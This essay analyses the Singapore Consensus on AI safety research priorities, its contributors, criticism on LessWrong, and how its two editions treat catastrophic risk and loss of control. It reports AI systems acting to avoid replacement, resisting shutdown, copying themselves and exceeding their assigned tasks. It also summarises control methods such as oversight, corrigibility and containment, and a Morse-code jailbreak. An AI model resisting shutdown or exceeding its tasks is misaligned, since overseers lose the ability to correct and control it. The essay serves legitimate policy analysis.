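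Zaidi (2026), in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, reported Wong's call for a watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements. Wong then made a more modest proposal, telling an online meeting of leaders on 28 October that interested countries should try out a system for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). They would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to record, then look for secure ways to exchange it. Wong argued that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although the governments and businesses that use the models run into failures too.

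The pilot would be voluntary, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway, the hosts, promised further talks among experts, but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the idea.

The evidence linking these proposals to the Singapore Consensus is circumstantial. It is strongest for incident reporting, which the ministers had discussed at the roundtable in May 2025. Three months before Wong spoke, Bengio and colleagues had named shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest and compared it to how competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Wong also used aviation as his model.

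But AsiaOne and EconoTimes both connect the pilot with the September call, and there were more immediate reasons for concern. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that their models had acted beyond the tasks they were given. The idea of incident reporting was also circulating widely by then. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reported that in September another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, had named incident reporting as common ground between countries with different approaches to regulation.

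The case for a link to the UN convention is weaker, since a treaty lies outside the scope of both editions. The 2026 edition includes research that a treaty would need, such as hardware that could let a state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. Teo said in May that the UNDP was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the exchange with the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports that Teo spoke at that dialogue, held in Geneva in July, about the need for governance frameworks. Singapore evidently wanted the scientists' work to reach the UN, but that is not evidence that Balakrishnan got the idea of a convention from them.

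## Praise for its breadth and doubts about its attention to catastrophic risk

Much of the praise for the Singapore Consensus was for its breadth, either in the people who worked on it or in the research it lists. At least one reader disliked the breadth. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many users fear that AI could cause human extinction, thought the list had very little to do with that risk.

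### Who took part

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called the conference "notable" in its newsletter issue *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* (2025), both for its sponsor, the government of Singapore, and for its participants. According to the newsletter, every national AI safety institute took part, including those of the United States and China. The center had some involvement itself, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, is among the contributors.

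The American part of that claim is hard to confirm because the list of contributors includes no US federal official, though one could have attended without working on the text. More than 100 people came to the meeting, but the citation record for the SCAI report, dated 24 June 2025, has 88 entries covering 86 people, since Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred of IMDA each appear twice. The record also omits, without explanation, the Anthropic and Meta staff whom the report itself names as contributors.

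The range of contributors is still unusual. The 2025 edition's contributors include staff of the leading AI companies, Chinese scientists and government officials, as well as people who think some of those companies should stop what they are doing. One contributor, Malo Bourgon, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that anyone who builds superintelligent AI with current methods will probably kill everybody. The list also includes ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI products for bias and other everyday faults.

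OpenAI and MIRI disagree about whether OpenAI should build its next model, but they can agree that somebody should study off-switches. Neither has to concede anything more than that to endorse a list of research topics, so their agreement is real but fairly easy to reach.

The 2026 edition acknowledges in its conclusion that its contributors drafted it in English and represent only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

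### A shared roadmap and a common language

*Strengthening global AI Safety* makes the fullest case for the breadth of topics. In it, IMDA staff described three benefits they hoped their own agency's project would bring. Developers of local systems could use a shared research roadmap to follow international best practice. Countries, including members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, would have a common language for coordinating research and regulation. The project would also encourage universities to take up advanced safety research.

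The best of these arguments is the one about a common language, and the 2025 edition contains a good example that the essay does not use. Researchers define "alignment" in several incompatible ways. A common definition is that an AI system's goals and values match those its makers intended, but scientists do not know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. The Singapore Consensus notes that alignment research therefore concentrates on behaviour in practice, and that much of the field uses a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". With these definitions set out, readers from different countries and professions can at least tell when they mean different things by the word.

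The simpler definition is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophe, because a system could behave as intended in every test and still act differently once it had the chance. The contributors recognize this risk and recommend research on how goals form inside AI systems and how to detect them.

"Roadmap" is too strong a word for the 2025 edition, which lacks the order and dates a roadmap normally has. The IMDA staff also wanted early research to take account of regional needs. The 2026 edition does this in a small way by including safety tests in many languages among the field's persistent challenges.

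### The complaint on LessWrong

bpomo, a LessWrong user who signs an email in the same thread as Ben Pomeranz, had proposed a very exclusive conference on which AI safety work matters most. It would produce something like the list of open problems that the mathematician David Hilbert drew up in 1900. Researchers would argue for their own fields, then word the results they wanted so precisely that others could check whether anyone had achieved them. They might bid shares of a large funder's budget for each result. Forecasters would estimate what each would cost, and the organisers would publish a ranking by value for money.

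Another user asked how far the Singapore priorities captured what bpomo cared about, and bpomo replied "extremely little". bpomo called the list "public facing and everything-bagel-y", after the bagel with every topping, and said that most of its areas had nothing to do with reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). bpomo also found the proposals too broad and thought the bar for taking part had been too low in "seriousness about X-risk and openness/rationality".

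This comment deserves limited weight as a review of the document. bpomo admitted to knowing "very little" about it and to having skimmed one list, and the email in the same thread describes its writer as "pretty new" to AI safety. The comment's seven areas match those in the 2026 edition's policy guide, in the same order. The 2025 edition has no such guide, so the comment concerns the later edition and must have been written after that edition came out in July 2026. It does not directly address the 2025 edition, which came out after the Paris summit.

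The remark about participants is too harsh. Much of the thread is a discussion with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whose strategic thinking bpomo wanted more people to read, and Shlegeris contributed to the 2025 edition. Neither Shlegeris nor Bourgon is on the 2026 list, which helps bpomo's case a little. But the list does include Hendrycks, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, and representatives of ControlAI and of Palisade Research, which studies whether AI systems resist being shut down. bpomo could reply that every participant should meet the standard, but few meetings that include Alibaba, Microsoft and India's IT ministry would pass that test.

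Whether most of the seven areas ignore existential risk depends on how the term is defined. Elsewhere in the thread, bpomo says the main worry is extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence, and only the last area, loss of control, addresses that. If catastrophe also includes mass death, biological and chemical security counts too, since the guide explicitly mentions pandemic-scale threats. Open-weight models arguably count as well, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, including one that could help to make a weapon. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are a borderline case. Child safety and mental health are serious subjects but do not threaten humanity's survival, though the ministers Josephine Teo described in New Delhi would probably have put them first.

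### Catastrophic risk in the 2025 edition

The Decoder read the Singapore Consensus in almost the opposite way from bpomo. In May 2025, it presented the document as a call for research on keeping AI systems under control, with a focus "less on developing new models and more on ensuring oversight". The 2025 edition supports that reading fairly well.

The Singapore Consensus separates what a system can do from what it tends to do in its section on dangerous capabilities. It recommends that researchers try to elicit knowledge that would help with cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, as well as skills such as manipulating people, carrying out AI research and acting autonomously. They should then estimate how likely the system is to use them. The contributors admit that both measurements are immature. Existing tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and some faults are discovered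 only after release, as when one model was found to give bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code.

The Singapore Consensus devotes a section to loss of control, covering both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. It says that the systems of early 2025 were not capable of causing loss of control, although some had used what abilities they had in certain scenarios, for instance to avoid being replaced. Citing the International AI Safety Report, it says that some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. It also quotes the 2023 statement, signed by several heads of AI companies, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. In response to the disagreement among experts,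 it calls for better evidence, such as estimates of how likely each method of control is to succeed.

A further section deals with systems at or beyond human level that may resist their supervisors. It lists five lines of work:

- Scalable oversight, in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. One version has two strong systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge. The contributors warn that this might not work for superhuman systems.
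- Corrigibility, the property of letting an authorised person change a system's goals or shut it down. It is hard to guarantee because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before reaching it.
- Containment, which means keeping a risky system securely inside and intruders out.
- Guardrails made from AI that has no goals of its own. Such a system would estimate the chance that an agent's next action breaks the safety rules, and block the action if the chance was too high.
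- Human oversight and its limits. Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, holds that a controller needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls, which is discouraging if that thing can think far faster than any person.

The Singapore Consensus also suggests that developers could avoid the control problem by trying to build useful systems that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. It considers systems that combine all three the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain but is neither autonomous nor general, and a robotic lawn mower has only autonomy.

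The Singapore Consensus covers catastrophic risk in substantial detail. A reader concerned only with extinction would find many research topics in it worth funding, but would also have to skip material on watermarks, hallucinations and users' conflicting preferences.

### Catastrophic risk in the 2026 edition

By 2026 there was more evidence, and the new section on loss of control cites experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. The contributors treat these experiments as early evidence about separate components and repeat that current systems cannot cause a full loss of control.

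They also describe other ways control could be lost. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and some agents can already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. The contributors report "credible fears" that such systems could become something like an invasive species on the internet. Control could also slip away gradually as AI systems acquire economic, cultural and political influence. In the material on societal resilience, the contributors add a concern about AI companies, which now use their own models to develop new ones and to check their safety. They call for ways to measure how far this has gone, and for research on whether it could lead to an "intelligence explosion" too fast for society to manage. In the same thread, bpomo expressed a similar worry about AI systems that improve themselves.

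The 2026 edition is less thorough elsewhere. Its section on loss of control no longer quotes the statement on extinction or describes how much experts disagree. The title of the section on very capable systems no longer includes "AGI and ASI control problem", and only two of the five lines of work, scalable oversight and the goalless guardrails, still have their own entries there. Containment now appears as "sandboxing" for agents, and the companion report on agents discusses how to interrupt them. These methods are more practical than the theoretical work on corrigibility, but a way to stop a shopping agent may be of little use against a superintelligence that does not want to be stopped.

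In the same section, the contributors caution against "safetywashing", using safety to justify work that does not make anyone safer on balance. They point out that better oversight of very intelligent systems could also help companies build systems that no human can reliably monitor. bpomo made a similar argument in the thread, writing that narrow alignment and control methods do not solve the main problem and are "good optics for the labs".

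### Listing a risk and ranking it

Both editions have "priorities" in their titles, and SCAI's page about the 2025 edition says that research areas need to be "prioritised to enable more effective R&D efforts". But the 2025 edition is almost entirely a list of open problems in each topic, without a ranking that would help funders decide what to give up. It only occasionally notes that a topic is neglected, as it does with the deliberately flawed models that researchers use to test safety methods. A ministry could spend its whole budget on detecting deepfakes and nothing on loss of control, and still truthfully say that it was following the Singapore Consensus.

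This part of bpomo's complaint holds up best. He gave "scalable oversight" as an example of a goal too vague to be useful, and both editions include it under that name. Both editions come closest to what he wanted when they propose calculating the probability that a chain of weaker systems supervising stronger ones will succeed, but neither says what probability would be good enough.

The 2026 edition does somewhat better. Its summary lists three priorities as "critical" given the past year: misuse, open-weight models, and AI systems that resist oversight or undermine control. The policy guide, however, puts loss of control last and doesn't indicate that it is one of these three. Each topic now has a note on its advantages and difficulties, which helps funders compare topics. For example, the contributors are unsure whether studying the internal workings of models offers much practical value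 that simpler methods do not. They also say that improving tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. But they do not rank the three critical priorities, and they concede in the conclusion that "not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize*" the research.

Leaving the order open is defensible because how much to spend on loss of control depends on how likely it is, and experts disagree about that. A ranking would therefore have depended heavily on whom Singapore invited. bpomo's exclusive conference would produce a more focused list partly because its guests would already agree on which risks they feared most, but governments that did not share those fears would have less reason to follow the list.

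Breadth also takes less away from work on catastrophic risk than it seems to, because many of the methods overlap. The 2026 edition lists agreed risk thresholds, secure access for outside evaluators and shared incident reports as needs common to all seven policy areas. It also argues that handling today's cyberattacks gives institutions practice before larger dangers arrive. This argument is strongest for misuse, because future attacks may resemble current ones. It is weaker for a system that hides its intentions, because practice on systems that cannot do this well may not carry over.

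Some of the people involved did set out to discuss the order of priorities. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited researchers, policy specialists and others to a workshop on what was working in the 2025 edition, what was missing and what needed to change. The invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, lists 38 people as going. The workshop, which IMDA supported, included small groups on "overlooked areas" and a "priority mapping" session to decide what the next edition should emphasise. The hosts do not appear to have published the results. Concordia AI staff later helped to write the 2026 edition, so some of the discussion may have reached it, but the text does not identify which changes came from the workshop.

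The 2025 edition lists the Delphi method among its techniques for assessing risks that have not yet materialised. In this method, experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Singapore could apply it to the research topics themselves and publish the spread of answers, so that funders could see where the contributors disagree without the contributors having to agree on a single ranking.
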